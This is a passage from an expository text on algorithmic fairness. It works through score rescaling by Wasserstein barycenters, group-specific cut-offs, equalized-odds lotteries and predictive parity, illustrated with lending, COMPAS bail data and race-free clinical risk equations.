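Congress banned the practice in 1991 despite the committee's defence of it. Gottfredson argues that the committee had presented a political preference as a scientific finding. She sees no technical reason to compare people with the same performance rather than people with the same score, and thinks the committee paid attention only to the errors that supported its conclusion.

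She reworked the carpenters' results to show the errors it had neglected. Her simulation raises Black carpenters' scores until good Black and good White workers fail at nearly the same rate:

| Black carpenters | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good workers who pass | 8 | 14 |
| Good workers who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Poor workers who pass | 5 | 17 |
| Poor workers who fail | 24 | 12 |

Six more good workers and twelve more poor workers pass. Of the Black carpenters who pass, 55% are now poor workers, compared with 13% of the White carpenters who pass. The adjustment also does not equalise error rates as a whole, because 59% of Black carpenters who are poor workers now pass, compared with 45% of White carpenters who are poor workers.

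Gottfredson also objects that the adjustment does not match the committee's concern, which was for able people who score badly. The test wrongly rejects such people in every group, but the adjustment helps only minority applicants. Because offices refer people from the top down, it helps the highest scorers among them first. She adds that the committee underestimated how well the test predicts, which made the performance-based adjustment too large.

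She is right that no statistic could settle which comparison matters more. The committee partly conceded this when it wrote that psychometrics alone could not decide what use is fair. But the drawback of raising scores is usually smaller than in the carpenter example. Supervisors rated 78% of the White carpenters and 36% of the Black carpenters as good, which is equivalent to a performance gap of more than one standard deviation. The committee's first scenario, drawn from typical jobs, implies a gap of 0.18 standard deviations. When groups perform almost alike and the test is weak, raising scores lets through far fewer poor workers for each good one.

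### Moving both groups to a common distribution

A percentile is no use to a lender that needs the chance of repayment in order to price a loan. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, worked out how to give every group the same distribution of scores while changing the original predictions as little as possible. They used optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost. For two groups, the rule is:

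new score = own group's share × own score + other group's share × score at the same rank in the other group

Their example is a salary. Suppose 20% of candidates belong to a minority, and the median minority candidate would earn $40,000 in the current market while the median majority candidate would earn $50,000. After rescaling, both get 0.2 × $40,000 + 0.8 × $50,000 = $48,000. The total wage bill does not change, because four majority candidates each lose $2,000 for every minority candidate who gains $8,000.

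Groups A and B in the invented population are the same size, so the new score is a simple average of the scores at each rank:

| Rank in own group, from the bottom | Old score in A | Old score in B | New score in both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 50 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 51 to 80 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 81 to 100 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Thirty scores in A drop from 0.8 to 0.5, and thirty in B rise from 0.2 to 0.5. The average is now 0.41 in both groups. The distributions are also identical, so both groups have the same approval rate at any cut-off. The cruder correction of adding 0.18 to every score in B equalizes only the averages.

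### The price in accuracy

If the original scores are the best possible predictions, the correction adds this much to the average squared error:

added error = p₀ × p₁ × W²

where p₀ and p₁ are the two groups' shares of the population and W² is the average squared difference between their scores at the same rank. (This version of the Wasserstein distance counts large differences more heavily than the one used earlier.)

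The formula follows from the rule for the new score. If the groups' scores at some rank differ by d, each score in the first group moves by p₁d and each score in the second by p₀d. The average squared move at that rank is p₀(p₁d)² + p₁(p₀d)², which simplifies to p₀p₁d² because the shares add up to 1. Averaging over all ranks replaces d² with W².

The lender's group scores differ by 0.6 at 30% of ranks, so W² is 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.108. The added error is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.108 = 0.027, which raises the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.187. The AUC falls from 0.78 to 0.75.

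Most of that increase in error comes from matching the shapes of the distributions. The lender could equalise only the averages by subtracting 0.09 from every score in A and adding 0.09 to every score in B, which would add 0.0081 to the error. The crude correction added twice as much, 0.0162, because it moved only one group.

Rescaling also reduces the number of loans that are repaid. Suppose the lender still wants to make 70 loans. It approves the 20 people in each group with a score of 0.8, then 15 more from each group, chosen at random from those with a score of 0.5. About 47 of the 70 repay, compared with 56 before rescaling.

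### Who gets which score

Because the 50 strong applicants in A have identical records, the lender can't use those records to choose which 20 keep a score of 0.8 and which 30 fall to 0.5. Chzhen and colleagues break such ties by adding a tiny random number to each score before ranking people, so the lender would in effect hold a lottery. The same happens among the 80 weak applicants in B, of whom 30 rise to 0.5.

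More detailed scores produce fewer ties, so the lottery matters less, but people with the same record in different groups would still get different scores. In this example, a strong record gets 0.8 in B but an average of 0.62 in A, and a weak record gets an average of 0.31 in B but 0.2 in A. Within each group, however, the correction never places someone with a lower original score above someone with a higher one.

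The new scores remain calibrated in the population as a whole. For example, 30 of the 60 people who score 0.5 repay. But at that score, 24 of the 30 people from A repay, compared with only 6 of the 30 from B. A lender that could see applicants' groups could therefore undo the correction by treating a 0.5 from A as a 0.8 and a 0.5 from B as a 0.2.

Because the scores are calibrated overall, the accounting identity of Elzayn and Goldin applies to them:

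| Scores | Brier score | Miscalibration | Imbalance | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.160 | 0 | 0.0298 | 0.0298 |
| Common distribution | 0.187 | 0.0450 | −0.0102 | 0.0348 |

The correction more than removes the original imbalance. Repayers now average 0.54 in A and 0.56 in B, and defaulters average 0.28 in A and 0.34 in B. Equalizing the groups' average scores takes a bigger correction than equalizing the averages among people with the same outcome, which is also why the committee's two adjustments differed. The difference grows with r² and was negligible for the GATB, but the lender's scores correlate at 0.58 with repayment, so r² is about a third.

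### Results on real data

Chzhen and colleagues tested the method on five datasets. These are the results of applying it to predictions from random forests, a common machine-learning model. The gap is the largest difference between the groups in the share of people who score at or below any given level.

| Predicted quantity | Groups | Squared error, before and after | Gap, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
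| Violent crime in US communities | Race | 0.020, 0.033 | 0.45, 0.08 |
| Law students' grades | Race | 0.046, 0.064 | 0.11, 0.02 |
| Young Americans' grades | Race | 0.055, 0.070 | 0.55, 0.03 |
| Portuguese pupils' grades | Gender | 3.59, 4.18 | 0.45, 0.02 |
| University students' grades | Gender | 1.31, 1.49 | 0.10, 0.01 |

The gap almost disappears everywhere, while the error rises by 14% to 65%. The formula does not explain all of this increase. Law students' predicted grades hardly differed by race to begin with, so equalizing their distributions should have added little error, yet the error rose by 39%. Much of that increase probably came from estimating and tuning the models on limited data rather than from requiring equal distributions.

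An organisation can calculate the correction from people's scores and groups without knowing their outcomes, so a bank could use it before any of its new loans fall due. However, the correction needs many people in each group. The theoretical upper bound on the expected gap is 6/√(N + 1), where N is the number of people in the smaller group's sample. That is 0.06 for 10,000 people but 0.6 for 100, which guarantees very little.

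The same idea applies to a model's input data. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) credits Gordaliza and colleagues with first proposing to move each group's records to a common distribution, which they called total repair. Any model trained on the repaired records has less information about group membership to learn from, but it usually loses some accuracy.

### Going part of the way

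Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, proved that the best partial correction moves every score the same fraction of the way towards its fully corrected value. Because the added error depends on squared distances, moving scores a fraction t of the way adds t² times as much error as the full correction. Moving them halfway, for example, adds a quarter as much.

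| Fraction of the way | New score of the 30 people in A | New score of the 30 people in B | Gap between average scores | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.1600 |
| 25% | 0.725 | 0.275 | 0.135 | 0.1617 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.1668 |
| 75% | 0.575 | 0.425 | 0.045 | 0.1752 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.1870 |

Moving scores the last quarter of the way to full correction loses seven times as much accuracy as moving them the first quarter. Chzhen and Schreuder find that halving unfairness takes only about 8.5% of the accuracy loss of full correction, but they measure unfairness by squared distance. Halving the squared distance means moving the scores only 29% of the way, which would narrow the gap between the lender's group averages from 0.18 to 0.127.

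A partial correction that loses little accuracy may, like the crude correction, leave every decision unchanged. If the lender keeps its cut-off at 0.5, the halfway correction leaves the 30 people in A above it and the 30 in B below it.

Nor is moving everyone the same fraction the only sensible compromise. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, let an organisation set the largest distance between groups that it will tolerate, and show that the best correction depends on how it measures distance. Suppose the groups' scores differ by 0.1 at some ranks and by 0.6 at others:

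- Limiting the average squared distance shrinks every difference by the same proportion, for example to 0.05 and 0.3.
- Limiting the average distance takes the same amount off every difference until it reaches zero, for example leaving 0 and 0.4.
- Limiting the largest distance cuts only the differences above the limit, for example leaving 0.1 and 0.3.

The third option suits an organisation worried about the ranks where one group falls furthest behind. The second focuses on removing small differences completely, which may be hard to justify if the large ones cause the harm.

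An organisation can also choose which group's scores move most. Weighting the groups by size changes scores the least overall, but it moves a small group's scores most because the common distribution lies close to the larger group's scores. Chzhen and Schreuder point out that equal weights bring both groups to a midpoint, and that weights inversely related to size move the larger group most. If a high score means a high salary, the weights determine whether the correction mainly raises minority pay or mainly lowers everyone else's.

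### Moving only the top scores of one group

Some organisations may be unwilling to lower anybody's score. *FairPOT* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) leaves the advantaged group's scores unchanged and adjusts only some of the other group's. It treats the group with the lower cross-group AUC as disadvantaged. It then replaces each score in the top share λ of that group with the score at the same rank in the advantaged group. Choosing the top scores makes sense because outcomes are not yet known, and people with high scores are the most likely to have the outcome.

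Liu and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 1 on simulated data, bank marketing records, COMPAS, and 43,945 clinical records used to predict autism diagnoses. On the first three datasets, FairPOT had a higher AUC than the alternatives at every level of the cross-group gap. On the autism records, moving both sexes completely to a common distribution narrowed the gap more than FairPOT did but substantially reduced AUC.

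The invented population gives a different ranking:

| Correction | Brier score | AUC | Cross-group AUC gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.160 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Both groups, halfway | 0.167 | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Both groups, fully | 0.187 | 0.75 | 0.03, in B's favour |
| FairPOT, top 40% of B | 0.196 | 0.74 | 0.04 |

The top 40% of B consists of the 20 people who already score 0.8 and 20 who score 0.2. FairPOT raises the second 20 to 0.8, although only about 4 of them will repay. Moving both groups halfway removes most of the gap without lowering the AUC, because it changes the order only among people with the same chance of repaying. It puts B's strong applicants ahead of 30 equally strong ones from A, and 30 of B's weak applicants ahead of equally weak ones from A. An example with only two scores can't establish which method is better in general, but it shows that leaving one group's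 scores unchanged can reduce accuracy substantially, since the other group's scores have to move the whole distance.

Liu and colleagues also report that FairPOT improved both accuracy and fairness among the highest-scoring people, which would mean no trade-off there, but some of the accuracy gain came from a new model. Before applying FairPOT, they trained a second model specifically to rank the highest scorers well, and then compared the corrected scores with the first model's. They also measured only how well the scores rank people, not how far a correction like this can overstate weak applicants' chances.

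## Setting separate cut-offs for each group

A lender can also leave its scores unchanged and set a different minimum score for approval in each group. The scores stay calibrated, so the lender still knows each applicant's chance of repayment and can price loans accordingly.

### Why one cut-off brings the largest benefit

Suppose the lender gains 1 unit on each repaid loan and loses 1 on each default. An applicant who scores 0.8 is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 units on average, and one who scores 0.2 is worth −0.6. In general, a loan is worth making when

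s > loss on a default / (gain on a repaid loan + loss on a default)

which here means a score above 0.5. The applicant's group does not appear in the formula. If the scores are calibrated within groups, a score of 0.8 is worth the same to the lender in A and in B, and the lender loses money whenever it passes over a higher score for a lower one.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, applied this reasoning to courts that decide whom to detain before trial. If the harm of detaining someone is a fraction c of the benefit of preventing a violent crime, the court does best by detaining everyone whose risk of committing one exceeds c. They proved that under several group fairness constraints the best rule still uses cut-offs, but a different one for each group.

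Equal detention rates require the court to detain the same share of each group. The court then prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest members of each group.

If false positive rates must be equal across groups, the best rule is still a risk cut-off within each group. Suppose a court detains 10 people with a 10% risk of violent crime and releases others from the same group with a 50% risk. Of the 10 detained, 9 would not have offended. The court could release all 10 and detain 18 of the riskier people instead, 9 of whom would not have offended, without changing the false positive rate. It would then prevent 9 crimes instead of 1, with 8 more people in custody. This is a gain as long as preventing one crime does more good than one detention does harm. The same kind of swap can improve any rule that detains less risky people while releasing riskier people from the same group.

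The proofs assume that every crime does equal harm, every detention imposes the same burden, and only immediate effects matter. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, defend single cut-offs as a starting point but accept that these assumptions can fail. For example, lending standards that differ by group might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, and a diverse student body may benefit every student.

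### Seventy loans

With a single cut-off of 0.5, the invented lender makes 70 loans and expects 56 repayments. To make the same number of loans with equal selection rates, it must approve 35 people in each group. In group A, it approves 35 of the 50 people who score 0.8. In group B, it approves all 20 who score 0.8 and 15 of the 80 who score 0.2. It now expects 28 + 16 + 3 = 47 repayments, so expected defaults rise from 14 to 23.

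So 15 people who score 0.8 lose their loans to 15 who score 0.2, of whom about 3 will repay. Rescaling both groups to a common distribution also led to 47 repayments, because both methods take the same share from the top of each group.

The lender may not want to make 70 loans under the new rule. Beyond an approval rate of 20%, every extra loan to a strong applicant in A requires one to a weak applicant in B. If a default costs twice what a repaid loan earns, each such pair of loans loses money. The most profitable equal rate is then 20%. At that rate, the lender refuses 30 strong applicants in A and approves nobody new in B. Equal selection rates alone therefore don't guarantee that anyone in the less favoured group is better off.

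### What separate cut-offs cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the loss from imposing group constraints, using the Florida data from the COMPAS dispute. They used records of 3,377 Black and White defendants and trained their own model to predict whether a defendant would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. Every rule they compared detained 30% of defendants.

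With one cut-off, the court would detain 40% of Black and 18% of White defendants. Among people with no later arrest for violent crime, it would detain 32% and 14%. The researchers then found the group-specific cut-offs that met each requirement with the least additional crime:

| Requirement | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who are low-risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
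| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

"Low-risk" means only that the single cut-off would have released the person. If a court detains 300 of 1,000 defendants, requiring equal detention rates would put about 51 low-risk people in custody in place of 51 riskier ones. For every 100 violent crimes that released defendants would commit under the single cut-off, they would commit about 109 under equal detention rates. The third requirement has a smaller effect because it allows detention rates to differ when criminal records differ. The size of the effect depends on which factors the court treats as legitimate, and if the court accepts every recorded factor, the requirement has no effect.

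These estimates use arrests to measure crime, although Corbett-Davies and Goel note that researchers consider arrests for violence less distorted by policing than arrests for minor offences. The estimates also hold the number of detainees fixed, but a county could reduce the racial gap in other ways, such as supervising more people outside jail.

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that separate cut-offs can harm both groups. They suppose that the best single cut-off is a 25% risk of violent crime, meaning that society would detain four people to prevent one crime. Equalizing false positive rates then requires cut-offs of 17% for one group and 31% for the other. The 17% cut-off must apply to White defendants, whose estimated risks are generally lower. (The paper assigns the two numbers to the opposite groups, which contradicts its own conclusion that White defendants face the stricter rule.) A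 White defendant with a 20% risk goes to jail for too little benefit, while a Black defendant with a 28% risk goes free. Any victim of the released defendant is likely to come from that defendant's own community.

This argument holds only if detaining any defendant does the same amount of harm. If detaining a Black defendant did about a quarter more harm, 31% would be the right cut-off for Black defendants even without a fairness requirement. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention this possibility but don't estimate the harm.

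### Equalized odds by lottery

Separate cut-offs can equalize either the true positive rates or the false positive rates, but usually not both. Hardt, Price and Srebro equalized both in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) by making some decisions at random.

The method starts with each group's ROC curve, a graph of its true positive rate against its false positive rate at every possible cut-off. Equalized odds requires every group to be at the same point on the graph. A single cut-off can only place a group on its own curve, so using one cut-off per group works only where the curves meet. Choosing between cut-offs at random can also place a group below its curve, down to the line for random guessing.

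Each group therefore gets two cut-offs. The lender approves everyone above the higher one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and approves people in between with a fixed probability. The best point that all groups can reach lies on whichever group's curve is lowest at that point, so the lender must in effect judge every group as poorly as the one for which its scores work worst.

The table compares ways for the invented lender to make 70 loans. Its applicants have only two scores, so it needs lotteries for every rule except the first, and the figures are averages.

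| Rule | Score 0.8, A | Score 0.2, A | Score 0.8, B | Score 0.2, B | Expected repayments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One cut-off | 50 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 56 |
| Equal selection rates | 35 | 0 | 20 | 15 | 47 |
| Equal opportunity | 36.5 | 0 | 20 | 13.5 | 47.9 |
| Equalized odds | 34.9 | 3.5 | 20 | 11.6 | 46.9 |

Under equalized odds, the lender approves 57% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups. It could be more accurate in A, but half of B's repayers have weak records, and A's rates must match B's. To match them, the lender refuses 15 strong applicants in A and approves a few weak ones. Equalizing error rates also still conflicts with predictive parity, the problem Penn and Patty set out to resolve, because about 75% of approved applicants repay in A, compared with 58% in B.

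Hardt and colleagues tested the rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, using four racial groups and assuming a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers don't default. A single cut-off earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and equal approval rates 69.8%. Earning the maximum required separate cut-offs because the same credit score went with different default rates in different groups, and a single cut-off is best only when scores are calibrated within groups.

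The percentages are more reliable for ranking the rules than for estimating a bank's actual losses, because the researchers counted a default on any of a person's accounts, which is far more common than a default on one new loan.

Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in making the lender bear the losses from poor predictions, because the lender can collect better data on the group it predicts least accurately and applicants can't. Their method needs only scores, group membership and past outcomes.

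### What the lottery does to individual applicants

*Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) examines how this method treats particular borrowers in the same credit data, where scores run from 0 to 100. White applicants with scores from about 25 to 50 have a 50% chance of a loan, decided by lottery.

- An applicant who scores 49.5 has the same chance as one who scores 25, although the second is 6.6 times as likely to default.
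- An applicant who scores 24.5 has no chance at all, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one who scores 25.
- Black applicants in their own group's lottery have a 97.2% chance, which no White applicant can get at any score.

The sudden jumps violate the Lipschitz condition. So does an ordinary cut-off, but the lottery creates two jumps and ignores all differences between them.

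Small and colleagues replace the flat lottery, which has a fixed probability p, with a chance that rises steadily between the two cut-offs. In their simplest version, the chance rises in a straight line from 0 at the lower cut-off to p at a point 1 − p of the way across, then in another straight line to 1 at the upper cut-off. The average chance across the range is still p, but applicants are not spread evenly across it, so the error rates can shift. The researchers therefore search again for cut-offs and probabilities that equalize the error rates.

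On the credit data, the new curves changed accuracy by less than 0.02 percentage points in each group and kept the error rates almost equal. Depending on the curve, the White applicant with a score of 49.5 became 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one with a score of 25. With straight lines, one extra point of credit score raises the chance of a loan by at most 4.4 percentage points for White applicants and 22 for Black applicants, so a small difference in score can still matter a great deal for Black applicants. The smoothest curve reduces these maximums to 2.7 and 9.2 percentage points.

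This is a clear improvement on the flat lottery because it gives up almost nothing, but it makes treatment more consistent only within each group. Small and colleagues assume two people from different groups are never similar enough to compare. A Black and a White applicant with the same score can still have very different chances, and the choice between applicants with identical records is still random.

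### Equal predictive value

The invented lender's single cut-off produces equal predictive value across groups, but it might not if the scores were more varied. If most approved applicants score 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in another, the two groups' approved applicants will repay at different rates, even though the scores are calibrated and everyone passed the same cut-off.

*Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) derives the most profitable way to equalize predictive value. Once a bank has fixed the share of approved applicants who must repay, each loan earns the same on average, so the bank wants to make as many loans as it can. If the required share is above a group's base rate, the bank approves applicants in order from most to least likely to repay, until the expected share who repay falls to the required level. If the required share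 is below the base rate, approving everyone would leave the share too high, so the bank does best by starting with the applicants least likely to repay and working upwards, refusing the group's best applicants.

One example is a simulated bank that gains 7 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default, so its best single cut-off is a 0.3 chance of repayment. One group has 20,000 members and a base rate of 39%, and the other has 2,000 members and a base rate of 60%. The best predictive value that both groups can share is 56%. To reach it, the bank raises the larger group's cut-off to 0.37. In the smaller group, it approves everyone whose chance of repayment is below 0.84 and refuses everyone above that.

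Ordinary cut-offs can have perverse results even if a regulator bans upper limits. When the two simulated groups are the same size, the best rule raises the cut-off to 0.44 for the group with the lower base rate and lowers it to 0.08 for the other. Baumann and colleagues found a similar pattern in the COMPAS data when they treated failing to detain a reoffender as ten times as bad as detaining someone who would not reoffend. The best single cut-off was a 15% risk. Requiring equal predictive value changed it to 27% for White defendants and 5% for everyone else, so the court would detain almost all non-White defendants.

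A stricter version also equalizes the false omission rate, which is the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, give an exact method for finding the best such rule when scores take a limited number of values, as most real scores do. The two rates are linked within each group:

base rate = share approved × predictive value + share refused × false omission rate

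For any share approved, the lender gets the best pair of rates by approving applicants from the top score down, with a lottery at the last score if necessary. It can reach worse pairs by mixing that rule with random approvals. Benger and Ligett map the pairs that each group can reach, then search the edge of the area where the maps overlap for the rule with the fewest or least costly errors. The method needs only calibrated scores and group membership.

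On American credit scores, it lowered accuracy from 88.2% to 86.8%:

| Rate | White, before | Black, before | Both, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved applicants who repay | 91% | 79% | 91% |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 20% | 13% | 23% |

The new rule still applies a simple cut-off to Black applicants, so the rise in their predictive value from 79% to 91% means a higher cut-off and fewer loans. No cut-off can produce the required pair of rates for White applicants, so the lender has to refuse some of them while approving others with lower scores. Baumann and colleagues had shown that equalizing both rates generally causes this kind of unfairness in every group but one.

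Accuracy fell less, from 81.9% to 81.7%, when Benger and Ligett predicted the incomes of men and women in California. The groups' rates still differed by about half a percentage point because the calibration was imperfect. With more groups, the maps may not overlap at all, and then no rule can meet the requirement while approving some people and refusing others in every group.

### Why error rates depend on more than the cut-off

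For a calibrated score, a group's expected false positive rate is

FPR = sum of (1 − s) over approved applicants / sum of (1 − s) over all applicants

The denominator of this fraction includes people who are far from the cut-off. Suppose 50 more people who score 0.2 apply from group A. The lender refuses them all, and nobody else's result changes. But A now has 90 defaulters instead of 50, so its false positive rate falls from 20% to 11%. Its true positive rate also falls, from 80% to 67%, because 10 of the new applicants would have repaid.

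Corbett-Davies and Goel give a more troubling example. If prosecutors began to charge more Black people with minor drug offences, and courts released them as low-risk, the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall, so the measure would improve because of a policy that arguably harmed the group.

Groups with equal base rates can still have different error rates, as Hedden's coin game showed. *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification* (2020) points out that groups with equal error rates at one cut-off can also differ when the cut-off moves. A lender that targets equal error rates must therefore recalculate its cut-offs whenever its budget or its mix of applicants changes.

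Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, because error rates are averages over everyone on one side of the cut-off, not just the people next to it. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) instead compares people at the margin, following the legal scholar Ian Ayres. If borrowers who only just qualify repay more often in B than in A, the lender is holding B to a higher standard. A single cut-off on scores that are calibrated within groups passes this test automatically.

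A lender or court with a target for the false positive rate can also meet it by making its predictions worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel started with a model whose AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for White defendants. They merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants into larger and larger categories and gave everyone in a category its average risk. With the cut-off fixed at 25%, the two groups' false positive rates became equal when the AUC for Black defendants had dropped to 0.57, barely better than guessing. The Black defendants whom the court detained were then the unlucky ones rather than the riskiest.

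They use this result against Hardt and colleagues' argument that equal error rates encourage better data. The objection is strong against equalizing false positive rates alone but weaker against full equalized odds, because cruder scores also identify fewer of the people who would reoffend, and the resulting gap in true positive rates would reveal the problem.

Unequal error rates can still reveal that a court has left information out of its risk scores, even when the scores are calibrated. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a court that detains anyone with a risk above 30%. It gives Black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but gives every White defendant 20%, the average risk in both groups. It therefore detains only Black defendants, so its false positive rate for White defendants is zero.

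But error rates can't show what causes a gap between groups. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases with identical scores, outcomes and group membership. In one, the score uses something like the language a person speaks at home, which predicts repayment only because it reveals their group. In the other, it uses income, which affects repayment directly. No test based only on scores, outcomes and groups can distinguish the two cases. A lender that finds unequal error rates should therefore examine what goes into its scores before it changes anyone's cut-off.

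## Leaving group membership out of the score

Rescaling scores and setting separate cut-offs both require the scorer to know each person's group. Many organisations would rather not use group membership. A group-blind score gives two people with identical files the same number, but that number may be wrong for both.

Medicine provides some of the best evidence on this trade-off, because doctors have long used race in risk equations and have recently removed it from several. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) reports that at least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity. By May 2026, medical societies had dropped race from equations for lung function, kidney function, heart risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two societies had refused to drop it from calculators for chest surgery and osteoporotic fractures, because they thought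 the loss of accuracy would be unfair to underserved patients.

### Averaging over groups

The group-blind score for a person with record X is an average of the risks that people with record X face in each group:

P(y = 1 | X) = Σ P(y = 1 | X, g) × P(g | X)

Here g is a group and P(g | X) is the share of people with record X who belong to it. Statisticians call this averaging "marginalization."

The invented lender's scores are group-blind, and this does no harm, because applicants with the same record repay equally often in A and B. But take the earlier variation in which 90% of strong applicants repay in A and only 55% in B. Five-sevenths of the strong applicants belong to A, so their group-blind score is

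0.90 × 5/7 + 0.55 × 2/7 = 0.80

The group-blind score is right for strong applicants as a whole, but 10 points too low for those in A and 25 points too high for those in B. The error is larger for B because more of the strong applicants are in A, so the average is closer to A's rate. A group-blind score is therefore miscalibrated within groups whenever outcome rates differ between groups among people with the same score.

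Averaging doesn't necessarily remove information about group membership. If almost everyone in a postcode belongs to B, a score that uses postcodes will give its residents a number close to B's rate. Adibi and Sadatsafavi note that some AI models can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray, although people can't see any sign of it in the image. Leaving out group membership also doesn't make the groups' average scores equal, which would require a further step such as a penalty during training.

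### Three diseases

In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) estimated how much patients lose when scores for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer ignore race. For each disease, they started with a race-aware model that doctors were advised to use. To get a score that ignored race, they ran the model once for each racial group, keeping the patient's other details the same, and took a weighted average of the results. The weights came from a regression that predicted race from the other risk factors.

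The researchers applied the heart and breast cancer models to a national health survey from 2011 to 2018, and the lung cancer model to a screening trial with about 54,000 participants. About 90% of the trial's participants were White, so the researchers reweighted the sample to match the American population.

If we take the race-aware risks as correct, the group-blind scores were clearly miscalibrated. They underestimated the risk of heart disease and lung cancer for Black people, and overestimated the risk of lung cancer for Hispanic people and of both cancers for Asian people. Scores for White people, the largest group, barely changed.

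Coots and colleagues then measured how much these errors affected the value of treatment. They set the benefit of treating someone who has or will develop the disease at 1, and the cost of treating anyone at c. For a patient with risk r, treatment is worth on average

r × (1 − c) − (1 − r) × c = r − c

The best cut-off is therefore c, as it was for the court deciding whom to detain. Coots and colleagues assume that guidelines have set this cut-off correctly. With a cut-off of 7.5%, for example, treating a patient whose risk is 8.5% is worth 0.01 units. A score's net benefit is the sum of these values over everyone it selects.

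| | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment or test | Statins | Preventive drugs | CT scan |
| Cut-off | 7.5% over 10 years | 1.67% over 5 years | 2% over 5 years |
| Same decision with or without race | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Net benefit of group-blind score, per 10,000 people | 388 | 11 | 158 |
| Extra net benefit from using race, per 10,000 people | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.76 |

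Using race in the score adds about 0.5% to the net benefit for heart disease, 1% for lung cancer and 4% for breast cancer. The gains are small because changing a score changes the decision only if the score crosses the cut-off, and patients near the cut-off have little to gain or lose from treatment. For heart disease, about 200 people in 10,000 get a different decision, and together they gain 2 units, or 0.01 each. Their risks must therefore be about one percentage point from the cut-off on average.

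Minority groups gain the most: Black people for heart disease, Asian people for breast cancer and Hispanic people for lung cancer. But no group gains more than 17 units per 10,000 people for any disease. Even a gain of 2 units per 10,000 people, though, would total 10,000 units among 50 million adults.

These estimates assume that the race-aware models are right and that everyone with the disease benefits equally from treatment. If early treatment helps one group more, using race could be worth more than the table shows. But a developer who trained a new group-blind model could add other predictors and might lose less accuracy than with simple averaging.

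### When treatment is scarce

Losses near the cut-off are small only when the cut-off is the point where treatment is barely worthwhile. A hospital with too few places has to set a higher cut-off. Coots and colleagues consider a case where only people with a heart risk above 12%, the riskiest quarter, can get statins. Using race then adds about 80 units per 10,000 Black patients to a net benefit of about 533.

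Suppose treatment is scarce, so the cut-off is raised to a level between 11% and 13%. A Black patient whose risk is 13% but whose group-blind score is 11% then misses treatment worth 0.13 − 0.075 = 0.055 units, more than five times the loss for someone at 8.5% under the ordinary cut-off. Using race also changes the decision for more patients at the higher cut-off. For breast cancer, however, using race adds little even when treatment is scarce.

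The lender faces the same problem when it runs short of money. Suppose it breaks even when 60% of borrowers repay. If it knew the groups, it would refuse the 20 strong applicants in B, who repay 55% of the time, and save 20 × 0.05 = 1 unit, where a unit is the value of one repayment. Now suppose it can afford only 50 loans. A group-blind lender chooses among the 70 strong applicants by lottery, and about 40 of the borrowers repay. A group-aware lender chooses only the 50 strong applicants in A, and 45 of them repay. Knowing the groups is therefore worth 5 units instead of 1.

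But group B goes from about 14 loans to none. In the statin example, using race directs more treatment to Black patients, because patients with high scores get the drug. Where a group's lower scores lead to refusal, the same gain in accuracy can widen the gap between groups.

### The kidney equation

Researchers can measure kidney function directly, so they can test a race-free equation without assuming that the race-aware one is correct. Doctors usually use creatinine, a waste product of muscle, to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood, known as the glomerular filtration rate (GFR). Earlier studies found that Black participants had more creatinine in their blood than others with the same GFR. A 2009 equation therefore multiplied Black patients' estimates by 1.159.

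Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared this equation with two ways of removing race. One simply drops the multiplier, as some hospitals had done. The other fits the whole equation again without race. They also tested an equation that adds cystatin C, a protein in the blood that depends less on muscle. Inker and colleagues report these results for 579 Black and 3,471 other participants, with errors in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size:

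| Equation | Median error, Black | Median error, others | Within 30% of measured GFR, Black | Within 30%, others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 85% | 90% |
| 2009, multiplier dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 86% | 90% |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 87% | 87% |
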